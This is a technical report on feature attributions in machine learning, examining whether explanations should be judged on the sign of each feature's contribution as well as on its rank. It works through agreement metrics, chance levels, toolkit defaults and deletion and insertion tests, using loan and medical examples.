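# Order and Direction in Feature Attributions: Should Explanations Be Judged on Sign as Well as Rank?

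## What a feature attribution says: size, order and sign

A feature attribution assigns each input of a machine-learning model a number meant to show how much that input contributed to the model's output. The inputs, called features, might be an applicant's income, a word in a film review or a pixel in an image. Attributions exist because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction from their parameters. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe the standard practice in credit scoring, in which a lender picks the model that predicts best and then explains it with an attribution method.

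Suppose a bank's model gives each loan application a refusal score from 0 to 100, and the bank turns down anything above 50. The average application scores 30. One applicant scores 72 and gets a refusal. An attribution method divides the 42 points between this applicant and the average among the four features that the model uses:

| Feature | Attribution (points) | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
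| Monthly debt payments | +31 | 1 |
| Past bankruptcy | +18 | 2 |
| Income | −12 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | +5 | 4 |

The size of each number, ignoring the plus or minus, is its magnitude. Sorting the features from largest magnitude to smallest gives the importance ranking. The sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Here the debts, the bankruptcy and the credit history raised the refusal score, and the income lowered it. Readers need to know which output the numbers describe to interpret the signs. If the model had scored approval instead of refusal, all four signs would flip and the ranking would stay the same.

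A list of the "most important features" in this refusal would give debt payments, bankruptcy, income and credit history in order, without their sizes or signs. An applicant who sees it will probably conclude that income was a reason for the refusal, although it was the only feature in the application's favour. The list would also look the same if another method had scored the bankruptcy at −18. Such cases occur. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna, Han and colleagues, a data scientist described one explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed towards a loan denial and another in which it contributed against it. The data scientist was willing to trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

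A written explanation can also get the signs of an attribution wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four most influential features in a credit decision, with their signs, and asked it to write a short rationale. In the case they audited, the rationale reversed the direction of three. This is a single documented failure of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't establish an error rate, but checking only whether the rationale named the right features would have missed it.

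A ranking also omits the size of each attribution. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how sorting numerical features into bins affects attributions. The binning did not change the models' accuracy on unseen data. With one common method, it changed the magnitudes by up to 59 times the method's own sampling noise. But the top three features never changed, and the median rank correlation (1 means an identical order) never fell below 0.979. Binning would therefore make no difference to someone who only wants a shortlist, but someone who has to tell an applicant whether age mattered a lot or a little would be working from different numbers.

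### Which scores carry a sign

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature increases slightly. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed it as an explanation in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They took its sign to show whether the prediction would rise or fall if the feature increased a little, and its absolute value to show how strong the influence is. Influential work on images discarded the sign. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by the absolute value of the gradient to produce a saliency map. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that a step like this loses the direction of change. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left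 saliency maps out of their comparison because absolute values mix evidence for a class with evidence against it.

Other methods aim to measure a feature's contribution instead of a rate, and this requires a baseline to compare against. The baseline is an input, or set of inputs, that represents the feature's absence. In the loan example, it was the average application. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to ordinary blame, because when people blame something, they have in mind what would have happened without it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including an input of all zeros, a sample from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy.

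Three widely used methods work this way, and all of them give signed scores:

- **Gradient times input** multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, present it as an approximation of what setting the input to zero would do to the output, so zero is its baseline even when nobody mentions one.
- **Integrated Gradients**, from Sundararajan and colleagues, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance each feature travelled.
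- **SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average prediction, adds the features' actual values one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages those changes over every possible order of adding them.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, as the four numbers in the loan table add up to 42. Researchers call this property completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A score of −12 then means that the feature lowered the output by 12 points, and readers can interpret it without comparing it with the other scores.

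The meaning of an attribution depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input doesn't change, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct because they compare the same prediction with different baselines.

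Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation consists of the linear model's weights, which can be positive or negative. In one example, a classifier labels a patient as having flu. The explanation shows sneezing and headache in green as contributing to the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue in red as evidence against it. For image classifiers, however, they suggest highlighting only the regions with positive weight, so the picture can leave out the negative weights that the method computed.

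Models with an attention mechanism, including the transformers behind current language models, assign weights to their inputs, and many researchers treat these weights as importance scores. The weights sum to one and are never negative, so they have no sign to show whether an input counts for or against a prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that a heavily weighted input may count against the prediction. With a model that answers questions about images, they found many cases in which removing the 10% of image regions with the most attention made the model more confident in its original answer.

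### Contribution sign and slope sign

The last row of the loan table shows a second complication, in that a feature's contribution and slope can have opposite signs. The applicant has two years of credit history and the average is six. In this model, each further year lowers the refusal score by 1.25 points, so the four missing years added 5 points. The contribution sign shows whether a feature's present value raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline, and here it is positive. The slope sign shows whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly, and here it is negative because a longer history would lower the score.

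Both signs are correct. An applicant needs the contribution to understand why the bank refused and the slope to know what to change. Someone who mistook the +5 for a slope would advise the applicant to have a shorter credit history. The gradient gives slope signs, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give contribution signs. LIME can give either, depending on whether its linear model uses a feature's presence or its numerical value. Changing the baseline can also change the contribution's sign, since the applicant's two years of credit history lowered the score compared with no history at all.

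Slopes and contributions can also give different rankings. Ancona and colleagues imagine capital after ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Per dollar, the second investment adds nearly ten times as much. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second, which reverses the ranking. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) traces the difference to units, since a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input and a contribution in units of output.

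### One prediction or many

All of these scores concern a single prediction, which makes them local explanations. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over many predictions. (Some authors use the same words for something else. Ancona and colleagues, and after them *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), say "local" for slopes and "global" for contributions.)

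The most common global summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's SHAP values across a sample, ignoring their signs. A feature that adds ten points for half the applicants and removes ten for the other half scores 10, the same as a feature that adds ten points for everyone. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) warn in *φ-Table* against reading direction into such a ranking, writing that "importance and direction are distinct objects". If the analyst keeps the signs when averaging, the first feature scores zero and looks irrelevant. Signs can be almost evenly split in real loan data. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, applicant income had its more common sign in only 53% of the cases they examined.

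Some summaries do preserve direction. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) put the usual bar chart of average magnitudes next to a plot with one dot per person, for a model of mortality risk built on data from 14,407 people. The dots show that the model assigns men a higher risk than women. They also reveal rare measurements that barely show in the averages but matter a great deal for a few people. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports the mean signed SHAP value and the share of examples that have the majority sign, so readers can see how well the average represents individual cases.

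### Two ways to judge an explanation

People can judge an explanation by comparing it with another explanation of the same prediction or with the model's measured behaviour. Krishna and colleagues make the first comparison by taking the top-k features of two explanations, the k features with the largest magnitudes, and counting how many match in membership, place or sign. To make the second, people remove or alter a feature, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the attribution implied. An explanation that matches the model's behaviour well is usually called faithful, which is different from looking convincing. The distinction matters because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, people tend to favour explanations close to their own expectations over ones that may better reflect the network.

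Agreement between two methods does not establish faithfulness, because both can misdescribe the model in the same way. They can also disagree because each is correct for a different baseline. If one method scores the bankruptcy at +18 and another at −18, comparing the scores shows only that they conflict. Finding out which score describes the model, if either does, requires running the model with the bankruptcy removed.

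Both kinds of judging can include signs or leave them out. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, observe that tests of faithfulness usually use magnitude alone to choose which features to remove. Liu and colleagues test the sign instead. They replace the feature that has the largest weight and record a violation if the model's confidence moves in the wrong direction, for instance if it rises when a feature with a positive weight is replaced.

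There are three views on whether explanations should be judged on sign as well as rank. The first is that they should be judged on rank, because people mostly use attributions to find the few features that deserve attention, and rankings can be compared across methods whose scores have different scales. Liu and colleagues instead count direction as part of the explanation. They hold that a faithful attribution must get both the importance and the polarity of its features right, so one that ranks the bankruptcy correctly but gives it the wrong sign has failed. The third view is that signs matter but should be compared only between methods used to answer the same question. It draws on Koenen and Wright, who argue that much of the reported disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure and in the baselines they use. On this view, a positive score from SHAP and a negative gradient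 for the same two years of credit history do not conflict.

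## How agreement in order and agreement in sign are measured

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations, then proposed six measures, including agreement in order and in sign. Other researchers have reused these measures. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses them to test faithfulness by comparing explanations with a known correct answer.

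### The six measures

Four of the measures concern only the top-k features. Let T₁ and T₂ be the sets of top-k features for two explanations. Then T₁ ∩ T₂ is the set of features in both, and |T| is the number of features in a set T.

- **Feature agreement** = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k
- **Rank agreement** = |{s in T₁ ∩ T₂ with rank₁(s) = rank₂(s)}| / k
- **Sign agreement** = |{s in T₁ ∩ T₂ with sign₁(s) = sign₂(s)}| / k
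- **Signed rank agreement** = |{s in T₁ ∩ T₂ with the same rank and the same sign}| / k

All four measures range from 0 to 1. Feature agreement is the share of top features that the explanations have in common. The other three count a common feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both.

The remaining two measures compare the order of any features the user cares about, such as salary and credit score, or of all the features in the data.

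- **Rank correlation** = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the difference between a feature's two ranks. This is Spearman's coefficient, in the form that applies when there are no ties. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** = (number of pairs that both explanations put in the same order) / (n(n − 1)/2). The denominator is the total number of pairs.

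Krishna and colleagues don't specify whether their rank correlation ranks features by magnitude or by signed score, a choice that can change the result a great deal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) reuses all six measures and ranks features by absolute value.

### A worked example

Here are three invented explanations of one prediction, each with four features:

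- A = (+0.50, −0.30, +0.20, −0.05)
- B = (−0.50, +0.30, −0.20, +0.05)
- C = (+0.20, −0.50, +0.30, −0.05)

B has the same magnitudes as A, with every sign reversed. C has the same signs as A, but the first feature has dropped to third place and the next two have each moved up one. With k = 3, all three explanations have the same top features.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 1 |
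| Rank agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation, magnitudes | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rank correlation, signed scores | −1 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, magnitudes | 1 | 4/6 |

A and B are identical if judged only on order, although they give every feature opposite signs. Signed rank agreement is 0 for A and B, but it is also 0 for A and C, which agree on every sign. A low signed rank agreement therefore doesn't show whether two explanations differ in order or in sign.

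The rank agreement of 0 between A and C is also harsh. Four of the six pairs are in the same order, but no top feature has exactly the same place in both, and rank agreement gives no credit for being one place off. This can matter when features overlap in meaning. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used rank correlation over the whole feature set instead of rank agreement in their study of two Australian hospital datasets. Their clinical collaborator considered rank agreement uninformative because vital signs depend on one another, so the top features can easily swap places.

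Ranked by magnitude, the four features have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 in A and 3, 1, 2, 4 in C. The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Ranked from most positive to most negative, the features have ranks 1, 4, 2, 3 in A and 2, 4, 1, 3 in C. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 0.8. For A and B, the correlation is 1 by magnitude and −1 by signed value. A negative coefficient in a published table doesn't show which version the researchers used, because two magnitude rankings can also run in opposite orders.

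Ranking features by their signed scores orders them from those that raised the output most to those that lowered it most, which is not a ranking by importance. In A, the second feature ranks second by magnitude but last in the signed order, below a feature that barely matters.

### Separating direction from overlap

Every feature that counts towards sign agreement also counts towards feature agreement, so sign agreement cannot exceed feature agreement. A low sign agreement can mean that the explanations give opposite signs to the features they share, or that their top features differ. With k = 5, two explanations have a sign agreement of 0.6 if they share all five top features but give opposite signs to two of them, or if they share only three and agree on the sign of each.

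Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement measures direction alone, because it gives the fraction of shared features that have the same sign. This fraction is 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

In a benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues explained a logistic regression model of home equity loans with 23 features and used the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. SHAP's sign agreement, averaged over 1,000 predictions, was 0.195. Its feature agreement was also 0.195, so the ratio of the two is 1. SHAP gave the right sign to essentially every top feature it shared with the coefficients, and its low sign agreement came from the features it didn't share rather than from wrong signs.

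Even a ratio of 1, a perfect match, may depend partly on how the data and the baseline were set up. SHAP gives the sign of a feature's contribution, while a coefficient gives the sign of its slope. In a linear model, the two signs match when the feature's value is above its baseline and differ when it is below.

Dividing two published averages also gives a different number from averaging the ratio over individual predictions. Suppose there are two predictions, with k = 5. In one, the explanations share all five features and agree on every sign. In the other, they share one feature and disagree on its sign. The average feature agreement is 0.6 and the average sign agreement is 0.5, so dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives 0.83. The average of the two ratios is 0.5. Dividing the averages gives more weight to predictions with more overlap, which is usually sensible because a ratio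 based on a single feature can only be 0 or 1. The ratio is undefined for a prediction with no overlap.

Papers also word the measure differently. Krishna and colleagues divide by k. Brankovic and colleagues cite them for the definition but describe sign agreement as the fraction of common features that have the same sign, which, taken literally, means dividing by the number of common features. Readers need to check the denominator before comparing sign scores from different papers.

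Sign agreement also means little if a method never gives negative scores. Brankovic and colleagues compared SHAP with Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose scores are all positive, but measured sign agreement only between SHAP explanations. Two methods with only positive scores would have a ratio of 1 for every prediction, whatever the model did.

### Changes that leave a score the same

Another way to understand a measure is to ask how much an explanation could change without affecting it.

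Measures based on magnitude are unaffected by sign. With 20 features, 2²⁰ (just over a million) combinations of plus and minus signs produce the same importance ranking. Feature agreement, rank agreement, pairwise rank agreement and the magnitude version of rank correlation give a perfect score to any two attributions that differ only in these signs.

Reversing the signs of the scores changes their signed ranks, but adding a constant to every score does not. Adding 0.6 to each number in A gives (1.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.55). Two features that lowered the output in A now appear to raise it, but the signed order is unchanged, so the signed rank correlation with A is still 1.

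A choice of baseline could produce this kind of shift. The scores in A add up to 0.35. Suppose the model's output is 2.75 and the baseline output is 2.40. One method might divide the difference among the four features. Another might explain the whole output and spread the baseline's 2.40 evenly across the features, which adds 0.6 to each score. The signed order shows which features raised the output more than others, but not where zero falls among the scores.

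The same example shows that the sign ratio can miss sign changes. By magnitude, the top three features are now the first, third and fourth. The first and third were also in A's top three and are positive in both explanations. Feature agreement and sign agreement therefore both equal 2/3, and the ratio is 1, even though half of the signs changed. The ratio misses the second feature, which changed sign and dropped out of the top three, and the fourth, which changed sign and entered it. Setting k to the total number of features would catch both changes, but it would also give a negligible feature's sign as much weight as that of the most important feature.

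Multiplying each feature's score by a different positive number can completely reorder the ranking without changing any signs. For example, C is A with the first three scores multiplied by 0.4, 1.67 and 1.5. Changing a feature's units has a similar effect on a gradient. The slope per thousand dollars of income is a thousand times the slope per dollar, so changing the unit could move income from the bottom of the ranking to the top without changing its sign. Sign agreement can still change, because rescaling may move a feature into or out of the top k.

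### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two unrelated explanations will still agree to some extent by chance, and how much depends on the measure. The chance levels below are this report's own calculations, not figures from Krishna and colleagues. They assume that in a random explanation of d features, every ordering of the features by magnitude is equally likely, and each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest.

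Take the top k features of one explanation and compare them with a random one.

1. Each of the k features has a k/d chance of being in the random explanation's top k. The expected number in common is k × k/d, and dividing by k gives an expected feature agreement of **k/d**.
2. Half of the common features will have the same sign by luck, so the expected sign agreement is **k/(2d)**.
3. At each of the k places, the random explanation has a 1/d chance of having the same feature. The expected number of matches is k/d, and dividing by k gives an expected rank agreement of **1/d**.
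4. Half of those matches will also have the same sign, so the expected signed rank agreement is **1/(2d)**.

The expected rank correlation is 0 and the expected pairwise rank agreement is one half. The table shows the formulas applied to three of the settings Krishna and colleagues used: datasets of criminal defendants, German loan applicants, and news articles. For the news articles, each word is a feature and k was a quarter of the average article length.

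| Setting | Feature | Sign | Rank | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, d = 7, k = 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Loan applicants, d = 20, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| News articles, d ≈ 44, k = 11 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A feature agreement of 0.71 would be a strong result for the loan data, but it is the level expected by chance for the defendant data. The defendant data has seven features, so two sets of five must share at least three, and feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. A simple correction subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by one minus the chance level. A feature agreement of 0.8 on the defendant data then becomes (0.80 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.3.

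Comparing the measures directly with one another would also be a mistake, because their chance levels differ. For the defendants, a feature agreement of 0.7 is no better than chance. A sign agreement of 0.5, although lower, shows better-than-chance agreement on direction, since the sign ratio of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 is above the 0.5 that random signs would give.

The benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues includes explanations made of random numbers, which can be used to check the formulas for chance agreement. Rank agreement is the easiest to test because its chance level doesn't depend on k. For the home equity data, with 23 features, the formulas predict 0.043 for rank agreement and 0.022 for signed rank agreement, and the random explanations scored 0.046 and 0.024. For an income dataset with 13 features, the formulas predict 0.077 and 0.038, and the scores were 0.073 and 0.034. In both datasets,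 the random explanations' sign agreement was about half their feature agreement.

On the home equity data, SHAP's rank agreement with the coefficients was 0.029, lower than that of the random explanations. But its rank correlation was 0.291, compared with 0.002 for the random ones. SHAP's order somewhat resembled the correct order, but features were rarely in exactly the right position. This is a milder version of what happens with A and C. Someone who saw only the rank agreement would conclude that SHAP's order was worthless.

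Chance levels also help to interpret how agreement changes with k. Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement on the defendant data fell as k increased. Chance can't explain the fall, because the rank agreement expected by chance is 1/d for every k. Rank agreement is the share of the top k places where the explanations match, so it falls only if they match less often at the lower places than at the higher ones. Feature agreement, by contrast, must reach 1 once k includes every feature.

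Real attributions don't fully satisfy the assumptions. If 90% of the scores in each explanation are positive, two unrelated signs will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) instead of 50%. A sign ratio of 0.8 would then not be evidence that the methods agree about direction. Similarly, if one feature dominates nearly every prediction, we should expect higher rank agreement even between methods that capture little about the individual case.

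### Zeros and ties

A score of exactly zero has no direction. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat zero as a third sign, so two zeros agree with each other, while a zero and a score of +0.001 disagree. This makes sense if a zero means that the model ignores the feature, but less sense if the zero comes from rounding.

Zeros can enter the top k when an explanation uses only a few features. Suppose one explanation is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), another is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), and k = 3. Both give weight only to the first feature, so the software must fill the other two places from three tied zeros. If it goes by column order, it picks the same two for both explanations, and all four top-k measures equal 1. If it picks at random for each explanation, the expected feature agreement drops to 0.78, even though the explanations are unchanged.

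Zeros may also lower sign agreement below chance. Brankovic and colleagues compared SHAP explanations of two models that predict hospital readmission and found a sign agreement of 0.41 across all features, while random positive and negative signs would give 0.5. One possible cause is that some features had a score of zero for one model but not the other, which would count as a disagreement.

Ties between non-zero scores complicate ranking. Schwarzschild and colleagues, in the ranking they use for training, give tied features the average of the places they occupy, so two features tied for second and third both get a rank of 2.5. This works for rank correlation but not for rank agreement, because 2.5 equals neither 2 nor 3, and both features would count as mismatches against an explanation that separates them.

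Pairwise rank agreement also has a problem with ties. The formula from Krishna and colleagues records a 1 if the first feature in a pair is more important than the second and a 0 otherwise, so it treats a tie as if the second feature were more important. The tie therefore counts as agreement with an explanation that favours the second feature and as disagreement with one that favours the first. Swapping the order in which the two features are listed would reverse the result. Exact ties are rare among gradients of continuous features but common in explanations with many zeros.

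### Measures that mix size and sign

Some comparisons use the scores themselves instead of their ranks or signs. Cosine similarity multiplies the two scores for each feature, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two explanations as vectors. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each explanation's average score. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither changes when all of an explanation's scores are multiplied by the same positive number, which is useful when two methods work on different scales. The Python library lfxai includes a function for the average cosine between saliency maps.

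For A and B, the cosine and the Pearson correlation are both −1. For A and C, the cosine is 0.82 and the Pearson correlation is 0.86. Adding a constant to every score can change the cosine but not the Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average first. Between A and A + 0.6, for example, the cosine is 0.64 and the Pearson correlation is 1. Two attributions can therefore have a Pearson correlation of 1 even when half of the features have opposite signs.

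These measures have an advantage over sign agreement because they give more weight to the sign of a large score. Reversing the sign of A's smallest score, 0.05, lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.99, while reversing the sign of its largest score lowers it to −0.31. Sign agreement over all four features would be 0.75 in both cases.

The disadvantage is that one number doesn't distinguish a difference in ranking from a difference in sign. If only the third score in A changes sign, the ranking is identical but one direction is wrong, and the cosine is 0.79. The cosine between A and C is almost the same, 0.82, although every direction is right and the ranking is different.

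Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of explanations. In one, the Pearson correlation is 1 although the features rank very differently by magnitude. In the other, the magnitudes are identical and the Spearman coefficient is 1, but the Pearson correlation is −0.83. To train neural networks whose explanations agree with one another, they needed a single quantity to optimise, so they combined the two correlations, with a weight of 0.75 on Spearman in most experiments. They found that the mixture could give a better trade-off between agreement and accuracy than either correlation alone, although the best weight varied with the dataset and the measure. Such a mixture is a reasonable training target, but separate numbers for order and sign are more informative when reporting how two explanations differ.

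### Absolute values in evaluation toolkits

Many researchers evaluate explanations with ready-made software, so whether signs count can depend on a default setting. Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit, has a setting called "abs" that replaces every attribution with its absolute value before evaluation. This setting is off by default for most of the metrics examined here.

Faithfulness Correlation replaces random groups of features with a baseline value, runs the model on each altered input, and correlates the outputs with the attributions of the replaced features. Signs matter because a group may contain both features that raise the output and features that lower it, and their effects partly cancel. Absolute attributions would then predict a large effect when the actual effect is small.

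Quantus also keeps signs by default in Pixel-Flipping, which replaces pixels one after another in order of their attributions and tracks the prediction. Pixels with strongly negative scores therefore come last. With absolute values, they would be among the first, along with pixels that have strongly positive scores, and removing them could push the prediction up while removing the positive ones pushes it down. Quantus also keeps signs by default in its Completeness test, which checks whether the attributions add up to the right total and would make no sense without minus signs.

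Two other Quantus metrics, Sparseness and Non-Sensitivity, have the absolute-value setting on. Sparseness measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, and Non-Sensitivity measures whether the features with no attribution are the ones that don't affect the model. Neither property depends on direction. Xplique, another toolkit, likewise computes its Complexity score from absolute attributions. It divides each magnitude by the total and calculates the entropy of the resulting proportions, which requires nonnegative numbers.

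Quantus's *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* prints a warning that taking absolute values "may destroy or skew information in the explanation". But the sample code in the documentation for Quantus's Faithfulness Correlation overrides the metric's default, which keeps signs, and takes absolute values. The same code also asks for absolute gradients when it creates the explanations, so the signs would be lost before the evaluation began, whatever the setting. A researcher who copied it would test only magnitudes without having decided to.

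OpenXAI, the toolkit by Agarwal and colleagues, treats signs differently in different tests. When a correct explanation is known, its metrics include sign agreement and signed rank agreement, so direction counts. When no correct explanation is available, it alters the features that an explanation ranks as important and measures the size of the change in predicted probability, regardless of direction. An explanation with the right features but every sign reversed would lose points in the first test but not in the second.

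## The case for judging explanations by their ordering

Many people use an attribution only to decide where to look. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, give the example of a social media post that a model removed as misinformation. If the user appeals, a moderator has to read the entire post to work out why the model flagged it, and an explanation that highlights the problematic parts would help. Since the moderator already knows what the model decided and will read the highlighted parts, marking each with a plus or minus sign would add little. The explanation would be useless, however, if it failed to highlight the decisive sentence.

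Rankings can also help with debugging, even without signs. If a hospital's name ranks near the top for a model that should diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, the model has a problem whether the name raised or lowered the prediction. An analyst who wants to drop features also needs magnitudes more than signs, because losing a feature that lowers predictions can hurt accuracy as much as losing one that raises them. Lundberg and colleagues found that SHAP values averaged over a dataset were better for selecting features in tree models than two common alternatives, the trees' built-in "gain" score and permutation testing.

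Direction also can't be a general requirement, because some explanations have none. Attention weights are never negative, and neither are saliency maps made from absolute gradients. Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, highlights the regions that support a class and sets negative values to zero. Even a signed method may have no single direction for a feature whose effect rises and then falls, although a global ranking can still include that feature.

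Rankings can also be used to compare methods whose scores have different units. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a SHAP value is a change in predicted probability, while a LIME weight for a numerical feature is a slope per standard deviation of that feature. Dividing each score by the explanation's total puts the scores on a common scale but doesn't make them equivalent, so the paper describes its ranking results as more directly comparable.

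### How deletion and insertion tests work

Deletion and insertion tests check an ordering against the model instead of against another explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed them in *RISE* (2018). Researchers had often compared saliency maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects, but an outline can't show whether the network used the object in its decision.

The deletion test has four steps:

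1. Sort the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as black for a pixel, and record the model's output for the class it originally predicted.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until none of the original input remains.
4. Average the recorded outputs. This gives the area under the curve of output against the share of features removed.

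The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. For an input with N features, the two scores are:

- **Deletion score** = (1/N) × the sum, for k = 1 to N, of the output with the top k features removed
- **Insertion score** = (1/N) × the sum, for k = 1 to N, of the output with only the top k features present

A good ordering has a low deletion score, because the output drops early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied both tests to Grad-CAM maps for 200 images of hand signs. The Grad-CAM ordering scored 0.081 on deletion and 0.888 on insertion, while a random ordering scored 0.211 and 0.605. The random baseline is necessary because some models' confidence drops quickly whichever pixels are removed first.

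These tests can include explanations that a comparison of signs would have to leave out, such as those from attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a network's layers. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared rollout with seven other methods on models that answer questions about images. On correctly answered questions from one benchmark, rollout's insertion score was 0.541, and scores for the eight methods ranged from 0.493 to 0.603.

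Adding signs doesn't necessarily improve an ordering. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) masks different combinations of image regions and scores each region by how much of the variation in the model's output it accounts for. These scores can't be negative, so the paper also tests a signed version. The unsigned version had the higher insertion score in all four comparisons (0.370 to 0.258 in one). However, the paper gives insertion less weight than deletion because insertion mostly tests inputs close to the blank baseline rather than the original image.

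### Signed order or order by magnitude

The deletion test begins by sorting features, and as with Pixel-Flipping in Quantus, they can be sorted by signed attribution or by magnitude. To see the difference in the loan example, suppose the model adds up the effects of its features, so replacing a feature with its average value removes exactly the points that the attribution gave it. The applicant's refusal score starts at 72.

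| Order of removal | Refusal score after each step | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed: debts, bankruptcy, credit history, income | 41, 23, 18, 30 | 28 |
| Magnitude: debts, bankruptcy, income, credit history | 41, 23, 35, 30 | 32.25 |

Both orders come from the same correct attribution, but the magnitude order scores worse because removing income, which counted in the applicant's favour, pushes the refusal score back up. The usual test therefore suits the signed order. Lundberg and colleagues deal with this by running separate tests. In one, they remove the most positive features and check that the output falls, and in another they remove the most negative features and check that it rises. When they order features by magnitude, they measure the model's accuracy instead of its output, because features with large attributions can push the output either way.

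A test of ordering also catches some errors of direction when it uses the signed order. If an explanation gave the bankruptcy −18 instead of +18, the bankruptcy would be deleted last and the deletion score would rise from 28 to 38.75. With the magnitude order, the score would stay at 32.25.

But the signed order doesn't show where zero falls. Adding 15 to every attribution would change income's −12 to +3 and leave the deletion score at 28. The deletion curve does show income's sign, because the refusal score rises from 18 to 30 when income is removed, but averaging the curve into a single number discards that information.

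Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, showed that sorting features by signed SHAP value gives the largest possible area under the insertion curve when a model is a sum of separate feature effects. The same holds for an increasing function of such a sum, as in logistic regression. When features interact, this order may not give the largest area.

Suppose that either of two duplicate features adds 10 points, having both adds nothing more, and a third feature always adds 4 points. SHAP gives the duplicates 5 each and the third feature 4. Inserting the features in order of SHAP value produces outputs of 10, 10 and 14, an average of 11.3. Inserting one duplicate, then the third feature, then the other duplicate produces 10, 14 and 14, an average of 12.7. The second order also makes a better shortlist of two, because its first two features aren't duplicates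 of each other.

For deletion, the SHAP order is better. The duplicates' 10 points stay in the output until both are removed, so removing them first gives successive outputs of 14, 4 and 0, while removing the third feature between them gives 14, 10 and 0. The best order therefore depends on whether someone wants a few features that are enough to produce the output or a few whose removal would sharply reduce it.

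### Optimising the order directly

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, connect insertion tests to shortlists and defend judging explanations on order alone. They prove that if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1, the order with the largest insertion area gives the best shortlist of every length. The same test therefore works whether a reader wants three features or thirty.

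They concede that this assumption is unrealistic for many models, but they argue that anyone who presents a single map of relative importance already makes it, because otherwise shortlists of different lengths would each need their own map. This is a fair reply to critics who prefer another single list of scores, since adding signs wouldn't remove the problem.

Møller and colleagues then trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce orderings that do well on these tests. Its scores only rank features by importance and don't estimate how far the output would move, so the researchers avoided tests that assume a linear relationship between the scores and changes in the output. They also rescaled each explanation using its minimum and maximum, which preserves the order but not the position of zero.

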